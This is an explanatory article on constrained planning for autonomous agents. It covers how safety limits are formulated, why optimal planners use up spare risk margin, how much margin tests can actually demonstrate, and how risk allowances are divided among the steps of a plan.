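# Using Spare Safety Margin in Constrained Planning for Autonomous Agents

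## Safety limits, spare margin and why planners use it up

Constrained planning is the branch of artificial intelligence and control engineering that studies how systems can do a task well while keeping risk or harm within a numerical limit. For example, an underwater vehicle should survey as much seabed as it can with little chance of hitting the bottom, and a heating controller should save energy without letting the rooms go cold. In both cases, the designers write a safety constraint, a rule that caps some measure of harm or failure, and a computer searches for the best behaviour the rule allows.

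Agents that plan under a safety limit often finish well below it. The gap between the limit and the risk or cost that the agent incurs is its spare margin. Caution usually means taking more time, using more energy or covering less ground, so unused margin is often performance that the agent could have had, and a good deal of research aims to recover it. In the standard mathematical formulation, an exact optimiser uses the margin whenever doing so increases reward at all, though whether an agent should use all of it is a separate question.

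### Reward, cost and the constrained decision process

An agent, in this literature, is anything that repeatedly observes its situation and acts, such as a robot, a thermostat program or a language model that operates software. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. At each step, one number, the reward, measures progress on the task, and another, the safety cost, measures harm. Designers could include harm in the reward as a penalty, but they would have to guess the penalty's weight in advance. Tangri and Calliess (2026) warn in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that a wrong guess can lead to an unsafe policy or one the agent cannot learn.

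When the next situation depends only on the present one and the chosen action, with some randomness, the arrangement is a Markov decision process. A limit on the cost turns it into a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximise J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

subject to C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ ℓ

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each of H steps, ℓ is the limit, and E is the average over the randomness in the world and in the policy. Many versions discount later steps. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the problem more plainly as having several reward functions, where one sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do.

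The first line does not include safety, and a plan gains nothing under the second by having a cost below ℓ. Most of the behaviour described in this section follows from these two facts.

### What the limit applies to

The CMDP limits an average, which is one choice among several. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the constraint. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies to the total over a run or to each step, and in whether it must hold on average, with high probability or always.

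A hard constraint must always hold, or hold with probability one if the world is random. It suits a machine whose disturbances have a small, known bound. When uncertainty is greater, satisfying the constraint strictly may be impossible or may make the agent too cautious, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

An expected-cost constraint, the standard form in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), limits the average accumulated cost over many runs. It is popular because cost adds up step by step, as reward does, so reward minus a multiple of cost is an ordinary reward that existing algorithms can work on. The drawback is that low-cost runs offset disastrous ones in the average.

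A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, meaning that the constrained quantity exceeds its permitted value at any point in the run. An example is "at most a 5% chance of failure per mission". Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on accumulated cost can imply a chance constraint but is not equivalent to one. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also describe. If the expected number is below 0.05, the probability is therefore below 5%. But a low probability does not guarantee a low expected number, because one bad run may contain many unsafe steps.

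A planner can avoid this problem by giving the whole run a cost of 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the failure probability, so the chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint. Tangri and Calliess stress that this method has a practical weakness for learning agents. When failures are rare, almost every run has a cost of 0, so the agent has very little to learn from.

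A chance constraint also ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for this by averaging over the worst outcomes. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains it for a portfolio as the expected return in the worst α × 100% of cases. For a cost, the 5% CVaR is the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs. A policy that keeps this mean at or below the limit also satisfies the chance constraint at the 5% level, since the lowest cost among those runs cannot exceed their mean.

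Four invented records of a hundred missions show how far the forms can disagree. The damage limit is 5 throughout.

| Damage in 100 missions | Expected cost: average at most 5 | Chance: above 5 in at most 5 missions | CVaR: worst 5 missions average at most 5 | Hard: never above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in every mission | 4, met | 0, met | 4, met | met |
| 6 in 30 missions, otherwise 0 | 1.8, met | 30, broken | 6, broken | broken |
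| 90 in 4 missions, otherwise 0 | 3.6, met | 4, met | 72, broken | broken |
| 200 in 4 missions, otherwise 0 | 8, broken | 4, met | 160, broken | broken |

The size of the spare margin therefore depends on the form of the constraint. An agent that does 90 units of damage in each of four missions out of a hundred has 1.4 units to spare under the limit on average damage and one mission to spare under the chance constraint, but it exceeds the CVaR limit by 67 units.

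The choice of formula can also create margin that the task does not need. Tangri and Calliess replace the chance constraint with a bound that uses only the mean and variance of the cost. At the 5% level, their condition requires the average cost to be about 4.4 standard deviations (the square root of 19) below the limit, whereas 1.6 would be enough if the cost were normally distributed. This leaves fewer policies to choose from, which they accept because the bound stays stable when the permitted failure rate is very small. Staying further below the limit than the constraint requires is called conservatism, and designers sometimes want it. Mestres and colleagues calculate how far bias and sampling error can push a policy past its limit during training, and observe that tightening the limit by that amount brings the policy back within the original limit with high probability.

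### Limits relative to the safest achievable

All of these forms require the designer to supply a number, and the designer may not know which numbers are attainable. A lexicographic ordering needs no such number because it compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to break ties. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, maximise average reward among the policies that have the best possible probability of staying safe. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, supply axioms for such preferences. Their "Safety First" axiom makes any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, worse than any outcome without it. They concede that this fits only objectives that must not be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

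Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, found the strict ordering too rigid, because it turns down a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. They added slack: the planner may fall short of the best achievable value of the first objective by a set amount if that improves the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version. Keep every policy whose score on the first objective is within ε of the maximum, then maximise the second objective among those that remain. With safety cost as the first objective, the constraint reads

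C(π) ≤ C_min + ε

where C_min is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a journey. A slack says "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could"; an absolute threshold says "in 30 minutes".

Neither absolute nor relative limits are safer in general. An absolute limit can be impossible to meet in bad conditions. A relative limit can always be met, but the risk it permits changes with the environment. With a slack of four percentage points, a storm that raises the lowest achievable failure risk from 1% to 6% also raises the permitted risk from 5% to 10%, just when an operator might prefer to cancel. Relative limits also pose a technical difficulty. To guarantee a total shortfall of no more than δ, Wray and colleagues let each action fall short by only (1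 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that is a hundredth of the total, and Tercan and Prabhu judge that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want.

Wray and colleagues call their tolerances "slack variables", an unfortunate name because in control engineering a slack variable usually lets the solution exceed a constraint. In the usual construction, given by Schoellig and colleagues, the designer replaces the rule g ≤ 0 with g ≤ s, where s is zero or more, and adds a penalty on s to the objective. The controller then still has an answer when no action satisfies the original rule. Spare margin is instead the distance an agent has left before it reaches the limit. An agent at 3% risk under a 5% limit has two percentage points of spare margin and a slack variable of zero. At 7% risk, it has no spare margin and a slack variable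 of two percentage points.

### A mission of ten steps

Suppose a mission has ten steps. The agent can take each step carefully, for a reward of 1 and a 0.1% chance of failure, or fast, for a reward of 2 and a 1% chance. Failures are independent, and the limit is a 5% chance of failure for the whole mission. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward counts every planned step whether or not the mission fails. With k fast steps the reward is 10 + k, and the risk is

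1 − 0.99^k × 0.999^(10 − k)

| Fast steps | Reward | Failure risk | Position against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0% | 4.0 points spare |
| 4 | 14 | 4.5% | 0.5 points spare |
| 5 | 15 | 5.4% | 0.4 points over |
| 10 | 20 | 9.6% | 4.6 points over |

The all-careful plan leaves four-fifths of the allowance unused. Four fast steps are the most that a fixed plan can include, and even then about half a point is left over, too little for a fifth fast step, which would add 0.86 points. A planner that may toss a coin can use the remainder. It plans four fast steps and takes a fifth one fast with probability p, where

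4.515% + p × 0.860% = 5%

This gives p ≈ 0.56. The average reward is then 14.56 and the risk is exactly 5%.

At this margin, each extra unit of reward adds 0.0086 to the probability of failure. The limit's shadow price, the extra task reward gained per unit increase in the allowed failure probability, is therefore 1/0.0086, or about 116. Raising the limit from 5% to 5.1% adds about 0.116 units of reward to the average mission, which over a thousand missions comes to 116 units and one more expected failure. Whoever set the limit can use this figure to check it. The 5% limit is too loose if a failure does more harm than 116 units of reward can justify, and too tight if it does much less.

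### Why the best plan sits on the limit

The example follows a general rule called complementary slackness, where "slackness" refers to spare margin. If loosening the limit would raise the achievable reward, the optimal policy lies on the limit. If the optimal policy leaves margin, the shadow price is zero. With λ for the shadow price and π* for the optimal policy,

λ × (ℓ − C(π*)) = 0

An optimal policy can leave margin only if no other policy earns more reward at any level of risk. Suppose policy A is optimal and its cost is strictly below the limit, but a riskier policy B earns more. If the planner randomly chooses B with probability q before each run, and A otherwise, the average cost becomes (1 − q)C(A) + qC(B). For small enough q, this stays below the limit and the average reward rises, so A was not optimal. In the ten-step mission, the planner leaves margin only once the limit passes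 9.6%, the risk of taking every step fast. Under a 12% limit, it would leave 2.4 percentage points unused because taking more risk could not increase its reward.

The optimiser uses up the spare margin because its objective has no term for distance below the limit. It will choose a plan with 5% risk over one with 1% risk for an extra hundredth of a unit of reward. If a designer sets the limit at 5% because that is the highest failure rate anyone could tolerate, 5% becomes the ordinary rate. Over a thousand missions, that means about 50 failures instead of the 10 expected under the all-careful plan, in exchange for 46% more reward. Any underestimate of the risk also breaches the limit, since no margin remains to absorb it.

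### Where the coin comes from

An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic problems under a discounting assumption. They contrast this with CMDPs, where the optimal policy may have to randomise and may also depend on the probabilities of the starting states.

*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains how a shared safety limit affects computation. Planners normally work backwards from the last step and choose the best action in each state separately. This fails under a shared limit, because whether the agent can take a risky action in one state and stay within the limit depends on the risk its policy takes in all the others. Planners can still use linear programming, where the unknowns are occupancy measures, the expected number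 of times the policy visits each state and takes each action at each time step. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the safety limit is just one more linear inequality.

The geometry of linear programs limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. An optimal solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, where each added inequality brings at most one extra action into use. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly proves that, for long-run averages with K cost constraints, the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. If the agent randomises only once, before it starts, *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) shows that a random choice among K + 1 complete plans is enough.

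With a single limit, two plans are enough, but they need not be similar. In the ten-step mission, choosing at random between four and five fast steps earns slightly less than taking all ten steps fast with probability 0.47 and none of them fast otherwise. The second option also has an average risk of 5%, and it earns 14.67. It earns more because a mission can fail only once, so each additional fast step adds less risk. The first adds 0.89 percentage points and the tenth only 0.82. The shadow price rises only from 116 to 117, but the agent behaves very differently. Nearly half its missions now run at almost twice the risk limit, while the average satisfies the constraint.

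In the same example, a penalty is a poor substitute for a limit. A planner that maximises reward minus λ times the failure probability takes all ten steps fast, at 9.6% risk, when λ is below about 117, and all ten carefully, at 1.0% risk, when λ is higher. No value of λ singles out a plan with a risk near 5%. At the exact value where the two extreme plans tie, all random mixtures of them score equally, and only the limit determines the probability of choosing each plan.

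Designers who don't want to choose between plans by coin flip can apply the limit to every plan the coin might select, so that no mission starts with more than a 5% risk. The best plan is then four fast steps for a reward of 14. Half a percentage point of margin stays unused because no available action adds little enough risk to fit within it. Complementary slackness depends on being able to mix policies, and without the coin, reward rises in jumps. Loosening the limit to 5.1% adds no reward, while loosening it to 5.4% adds one unit.

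## Finding out how much margin is really spare

In the ten-step mission, the designer knew every risk exactly, so the unused half-point was easy to see. The designer of a real agent has weaker evidence. Suppose a robot is allowed to fail in at most 5% of its missions and fails in about 1%. The robot may be able to use the four-point gap to perform better, or the gap may be its only protection against a mistake in its model of the world. The designer needs to know what produced the gap before letting the robot take more risk.

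There are four common causes. The planner may use a formula that overstates the risk, or its search may stop before it finds the best plan the formula allows. The estimates that go into the formula may be pessimistic. Finally, the designer may have aimed below the limit on purpose, as protection against unknown errors. Calculating the risk in several ways separates these causes, as in this invented example:

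| Quantity | Value | Drop from the line above | Cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the failure rate | 5.0% | | |
| Target that the designer gives the planner | 4.0% | 1.0 points | Deliberate protection |
| Planner's own figure for its chosen plan | 3.5% | 0.5 points | Search stopped short |
| Same formula with accurate estimates | 2.5% | 1.0 points | Pessimistic estimates |
| True failure rate | 1.0% | 1.5 points | Loose formula |

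Only the margin from a loose formula, such as the common one that adds up the risks of the separate steps, and from a short search is plainly spare. Better mathematics can recover the first and a longer search the second, and neither requires new assumptions about the robot or its surroundings. A designer who lowers pessimistic estimates, however, needs evidence that they were too high, and a series of missions without incident may only be luck.

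Deliberate protection covers errors that nobody has identified, so a low failure rate doesn't show that it is surplus. Mestres and colleagues' tightened training limit was protection of this kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives another example, in a filter that changes an agent's actions as little as possible to keep it safe. The filter relies on a learned prediction of safety, and its designers include a "conservative safety margin" greater than zero. Removing that margin would make sense only if they knew how wrong the prediction could be.

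Margin can also appear during a run, as when a rover finishes a drive with energy left over, but a designer can't count on that in advance.

### A constraint built from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess use the mean-and-variance bound in Canary, a method that trains an agent in a simulator by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Canary is a useful case study because they measured how much margin the bound leaves. The agent works under a chance constraint, meaning that the total cost C of a run may exceed a threshold ℓ with probability at most ε.

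The derivation starts from Cantelli's inequality, which caps how often a random quantity can land far above its mean. If C has mean μ and variance σ², then for any distance d greater than zero

P(C ≥ μ + d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²)

Setting d = ℓ − μ, the distance from the mean cost up to the threshold, gives

P(C > ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If the right-hand side is at most ε, the chance constraint must hold. Multiplying out and collecting the σ² terms turns this into the condition that Canary enforces:

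(1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0

The policy must also satisfy μ ≤ ℓ. Squaring removes the sign of ℓ − μ, so without this condition a policy with a mean cost far above the threshold could pass.

With a 2% limit, 1/ε − 1 equals 49, so the mean cost must lie at least √49 = 7 standard deviations below the threshold. Some policies need all of that distance. For example, a policy that costs 100 in 98% of runs and 150 in the other 2% has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 7. A threshold of 150 is then seven standard deviations above the mean, and the policy reaches it in exactly 2% of runs. Because of such cases, no formula that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter and still hold for every distribution. Most distributions are less extreme. If the cost were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, it would reach 150 about once in a trillion runs, and a distance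 of about 2.1 standard deviations would meet the 2% limit.

To train on this condition, the algorithm must assign each step its share of the variance, which is awkward because variance depends on the square of the total cost. Tangri and Calliess add the cost so far, y, to the agent's state and give each step of cost c a second cost of c² + 2yc. If two steps cost 3 and then 4, their second costs are 9 and 16 + 24, which add up to 49, the square of the total. The algorithm then changes the policy in small updates aimed at increasing reward while approximately satisfying the condition. When no small update can satisfy it, the algorithm ignores reward and tries to reduce the excess.

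The formula is loose, but it gives a steadier training signal. In a batch of 1,000 runs at the 2% limit, a method that counts violations learns from only about 20 runs, while Canary learns from every run that has some cost. The advantage shrinks as cost-free runs become more common, and it disappears if no more than 2% of runs have any cost.

### What Canary left unused

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary and four other methods in three simulated environments with a 2% limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and receives a penalty of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The researchers trained every method 30 times in each environment with different random seeds, the starting values for the random numbers.

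The table gives violation rates and rewards averaged over the second half of training. PPO ignores the cost. CPO, in the version tested here, counts violations, while CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit the mean cost of the worst runs.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, reward 81 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, reward 123 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 |
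| CPO | 3.0%, reward 203 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, reward 48 | 4.5%, reward 7.3 | 35.4%, reward 1.0 |
| PPO | 69.4%, reward 1,321 | 51.2%, reward 69.0 | 30.8%, reward 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment, but it is hard to say how much reward it gave up for its margin. On EcoAnt, CPO earned two and a half times as much as Canary, but it broke the limit to do so. No method settled close to 2% there, so we can't tell what a policy exactly on the limit would have earned. PointGoal allows the fairest comparison, since Canary and CVaR-CPO each kept 87% of their seeds within the limit. CVaR-CPO earned 6.4 against Canary's 4.0, but with standard errors of 2.0 and 0.6, the difference could be chance. On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO was right on the limit and earned 0.93 against Canary's 0.67, but only 53% of its seeds stayed within 2%, compared with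 87% for Canary. Taking more risk didn't always increase reward, since CPPO violated the EcoAnt limit far more often than Canary and still earned less.

Some policies can also break the limit even when the average is below it. Canary's 1.6% on IcyLake has a standard error of 0.7 points over 30 seeds, which is too large for all the policies to be near 1.6%. Since a violation rate can't be negative, at least one seed must have settled at roughly 9% or higher. It would therefore be unsafe to treat the remaining 0.4 points as spare margin for every policy.

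Tangri and Calliess divide the unused margin into two parts. "Optimizer slack" arises when training settles strictly inside the region that the Cantelli condition permits, and so misses reward that the condition would have allowed. "Inequality slack" is the looseness of the condition itself. To tell the two apart, they calculated the left-hand side of the condition for each trained policy. A negative value means that training settled strictly inside the permitted region. A positive value means that the policy fails the condition, so if its violation rate is still below 2%, the margin can only come from the loose inequality. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds had negative values. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed failed the condition.

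The slack in a loose formula may not all be spare. The condition required the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the threshold, but the median policy reached only 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Cantelli's inequality then guarantees violation rates of no more than 2.6% and 3.8%, both over the 2% limit. The actual rates averaged 0.2% and 1.1%. Training missed its target, but the policies stayed within the limit because the inequality is loose. If the designers had switched to an exact formula and changed nothing else, a similar training error could have pushed violations past 2%. Designers who want to use this slack first need to know how closely the optimiser satisfies its constraint.

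Correcting for the looseness with a fixed factor doesn't work well either, because the right factor varies by task. In a separate IcyLake experiment with a cost threshold of 15 and 500 seeds, violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of whatever limit Tangri and Calliess set. In the main experiments, the limit ranged from 1.25 times the violation rate on IcyLake to 10 times on EcoAnt. A designer who entered 6% to get 2%, using a factor measured on one task, could therefore exceed 2% on another.

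### The danger of assuming a normal distribution

Instead of using Cantelli's inequality, a planner can assume that costs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, as some earlier methods do. This gives a much tighter formula, which lets the planner run much closer to the threshold.

The assumption would have been badly wrong for Canary's policies. Given their means and standard deviations, a normal distribution predicts violation rates of roughly one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess found that the real rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. A typical violation in these environments was a run whose cost was at least five or six standard deviations above the mean, and such runs occurred up to about once in every hundred runs.

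Someone who trusted the Gaussian figure would have treated nearly all of the 2% allowance as spare and let the mean cost rise to within 2.1 standard deviations of the threshold. Cantelli's inequality overstated the risk by a factor of roughly 3 to 13 in the same two environments. The Gaussian error was larger, and it was dangerous because it understated the risk.

### What test runs can establish

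The direct way to check for spare margin is to run the finished policy many times and count the failures. Suppose the limit is 1% and the policy completes 300 independent runs without a failure. It is natural to conclude that the true rate is well under 1%. To see how weak the evidence is, find the failure rate p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.99%

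This is the 95% upper confidence bound. A policy that fails in 0.99% of runs would pass this test one time in twenty. The test therefore supports the claim that the policy meets the limit, but it demonstrates almost no margin.

When some runs fail, the same method applies, but the equation uses the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer. Three failures in 1,000 runs give an observed rate of 0.3% and an upper bound of 0.77% (0.78% with the Poisson approximation). Under a 1% limit, the demonstrated margin is about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if calculated from the observed rate.

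| Failures and runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Demonstrated margin under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 0.01 points |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.70 points |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.77% | 0.23 points |
| 30 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.41% | 0.59 points |

After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free runs. Measuring a small rate accurately takes many more. The relative standard error of a rate p estimated from N runs is about 1/√(pN). At 0.2%, Canary's rate on EcoAnt, a relative error of 10% would require about 50,000 runs, which is practical in a fast simulator but rarely with a physical robot.

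The calculation also assumes independent runs, a fixed policy and test conditions that match deployment. Thirty runs on each of ten maps are not 300 independent runs if failures cluster on particular maps. If the testers chose the policy because it did best in these same runs, the bound will tend to be too low.

Even a large test gives little information about situations that it rarely reaches. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) compared how robot policies perform from normal starting positions and from the middle of a task that has already gone wrong. The study collected 2,000 situations in which, for example, a robot had lost its grip or moved an object out of place, and recreated each one by replaying the actions that led to it. On one of the two simulation platforms, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of normal starts but recovered from only 48% of the situations that had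 gone wrong. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded less often from normal starts (94.17%) but recovered more often (64.4%). The study kept only situations of middling difficulty, so 48% is not the recovery rate for everyday mishaps. But the reversed ranking shows that a policy that rarely fails in ordinary runs can still have little tolerance for error.

### Counting the random actions an agent can tolerate

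Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this tolerance directly as a safety margin, the number of consecutive random actions an agent could take from a given moment without losing more than a set amount of reward. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the idea. In Pong, the margin is large while the ball is far away and close to zero when it is about to reach the paddle.

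They first define the criticality of moment t for n random actions:

c(t, n) = expected reward under the policy − expected reward if the next n actions are random

The margin at tolerance ζ is the largest n for which any number of random actions up to n reduces reward by at most ζ on average. Estimating it requires repeatedly resetting a simulator to the same moment and trying different random actions, which is too slow to do during a run. Grushin and colleagues therefore pair it with how strongly the agent prefers its best available action to its worst, which takes almost no time to compute. They collected 1,000 moments for each agent and calculated both measures at each one. For every value of the fast measure, they found the 95th percentile of the reward loss after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. This gives a lookup table that converts the agent's current preference into a margin.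 On moments held back for testing, the percentile bounds were correct between 93% and 100% of the time, against a target of 95%.

The main result comes from the Atari shooting game Beamrider. An agent trained with the A3C algorithm suffered 47% of its losses when its margin was among the lowest 5%. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a human who supervised only those moments could prevent almost half of the losses. That is an upper estimate, because no human intervened in the experiment and the 47% figure refers to the last moment before the agent was destroyed, when it may be too late to call for help.

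The result was weaker for another agent, trained with the APE-X algorithm. Only 22% of its losses came at such moments. At the stricter of the two tolerances tested, its margin four steps before destruction averaged 0.99 actions, almost the same as its 0.97 average over whole games. The A3C agent's margin was a clearer warning sign, averaging 0.82 actions at four steps compared with 3.09 overall.

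The method can underestimate the spare margin. If the fast measure is unreliable, the same value can occur at both harmless and dangerous moments. The 95th percentile reflects the dangerous ones, so the harmless moments get small margins too. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the problem is the fast measure itself. Gaps between the tested numbers can also lower the estimate. An agent that could tolerate three random actions gets a margin of two, because the table goes straight from two to four.

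A designer can't subtract a margin counted in actions from a 5% failure allowance, because the two are in different units. The margin is more useful for deciding where in a task an agent can be less careful. For that purpose, the definition should use safety cost instead of reward, since a random action may do harm without affecting the reward.

Random actions only roughly resemble the mistakes that trained agents make, and later work has tested other kinds of action. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 points in 70 tasks, they sampled alternative actions from the model itself and let it continue from each one. The choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome at more than half of these points, but it had a large effect at around 10%, where the standard deviation of the final reward was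 above 0.4. Training only on actions at points that appeared critical gave better accuracy than the standard method while using 72% fewer actions. As a safety measure, however, this test fails when the model always chooses the same disastrous action, because the alternatives are then identical and the point looks harmless.

In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) look for the worst small mistake instead. They freeze a robot's policy and train a second one to add slight disturbances that make the task fail. They score each moment by how much the worst disturbance raises the chance of failure. When a simulated arm picks up a hammer, the score peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up with the handle. The gap between the best action's value and the average, a measure similar to the one used for the Atari agents, misses this phase.

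Giving high-scoring moments more weight in training raised success from 56% to 76% on one real-robot task and from 56% to 88% on another. Each policy had 25 trials per task, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. The method also requires the robot to fail repeatedly while the second policy learns. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult where failures have serious consequences.

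Disturbance tests can also form part of a wider safety assessment. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes a hazard analysis for a drone that divides navigation and landing into phases and searches systematically for disturbances that lead to losses. Training can help an agent recover from mistakes. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 pivotal mistakes by multi-turn agents, eight times each per policy, to see whether the agent could still finish the task. The base model recovered in 48 of 576 replays, and the model trained with the full method recovered in 419.

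## Dividing one risk allowance among the steps of a plan

The Atari tests showed that an agent can tolerate more mistakes at some moments than at others. The benefit of taking a risk also varies from moment to moment. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) illustrates this with a racing car that must reach the finish as quickly as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The car never follows its planned path exactly, so the driver plans to keep some distance from the walls. Keeping the same distance everywhere wastes allowed risk on the straight, where driving close to the wall saves no time. A good driver stays far from the wall there and drives closer to it at the corner, where the same risk shortens the path.

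Risk allocation divides one total risk allowance among the steps or parts of a plan. A better allocation can improve performance without changing the limit, but it usually also raises the actual risk, because the agent uses more of the allowance.

### From a mission limit to a distance from the hazard

Suppose a mission has T steps and may fail with probability at most Δ. Calculating the exact risk of a plan is difficult. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, explain that it takes an integral over the vehicle's possible positions at all the steps together, and this integral has no closed-form solution. Planners get around it with the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If F₁ and F₂ are the events of failing at steps 1 and 2, then

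P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(F₁ and F₂) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂)

Adding one step at a time extends this to any number of steps. The planner can therefore give each step its own limit δ_t. If

P(F_t) ≤ δ_t at every step, and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ Δ

then the whole mission fails with probability at most Δ, whether or not the failures are independent. In the ten-step mission, the risks of four fast and six careful steps add up to 4.6%, slightly more than the true risk of 4.5%.

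The planner next turns each step limit into a distance. Take an underwater vehicle that plans to be h_t metres above the seabed at step t. Currents push it off course, and its vertical error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_t. It hits the seabed if it sinks more than h_t below its planned height. The probability of this is at most δ_t when

h_t ≥ σ_t × z(δ_t)

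where z(δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability δ. The planner can now raise the seabed on its map by σ_t × z(δ_t) and look for the lowest path above it. The problem no longer contains any random quantities, so ordinary path-planning methods can solve it.

The required clearance depends on how many steps share the allowance. With a 5% limit and a standard deviation of 10 metres at every step, the figures are:

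| Steps that share the 5% | Share of each step | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25% | 28.1 m |
| 10 | 0.5% | 25.8 m |
| 5 | 1% | 23.3 m |
| 1 | 5% | 16.4 m |

In an example 20-step mission with a 5% risk allowance, the vehicle crosses a ridge during five steps. It can't dive and climb fast enough to follow the ground on either side, so it is far above the seabed for the other fifteen. A uniform split allows 0.25% per step and requires the vehicle to clear the ridge by 28.1 metres. Since the other fifteen steps carry almost no risk, the mission's actual risk is at most about 1.25%. If the five ridge steps share the whole allowance, each can take 1%, and the required clearance falls by 4.8 metres to 23.3 metres. The stated limit is still 5%, but the bound on the actual risk rises from about 1.25% to 5%.

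### Iterative Risk Allocation

A planner doesn't usually know in advance which steps will matter. That depends on the path, and the best path depends on the allocation. Ono and Williams alternate between the two in an algorithm called Iterative Risk Allocation:

1. Give every step the same share, Δ/T.
2. Find the best path that keeps the clearance required at each step.
3. Wherever the path stays further from the hazard than required, calculate the step's real risk r_t and reduce its share from δ_t to αδ_t + (1 − α)r_t.
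4. Subtract the sum of all the shares from Δ to find how much allowance is now free.
5. Divide the free allowance equally among the steps where the path is exactly at its required clearance.
6. Return to line 2, and stop when a new path improves performance by less than a small threshold.

Each step keeps a fraction α of its unused allowance for the next round, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. This helps because the path at that step may move closer to the hazard in a later round. In Ono and Williams's simulations, a larger α made the algorithm settle sooner but on a worse plan.

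With α = 0.3, the ridge example develops as follows, provided the same five steps determine the path throughout:

| Round | Share of each ridge step | Share of each other step | Clearance over the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 28.1 m |
| 2 | 0.78% | 0.08% | 24.2 m |
| 3 | 0.93% | 0.02% | 23.5 m |
| 4 | 0.98% | 0.01% | 23.3 m |

Most of the improvement comes in the first reallocation. After that, there is little unused allowance left to move.

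Performance never falls from one round to the next. When the algorithm reduces the shares in line 3, the current path remains valid because each new share still covers the step's real risk. Smaller shares can't make any new path valid, so the current path, which was the best before the reduction, is still the best. Line 5 then increases some shares and reduces none. Every valid path stays valid and others may become valid, so the next path is at least as good as the current one. The proof assumes that the planner finds the best path for each allocation.

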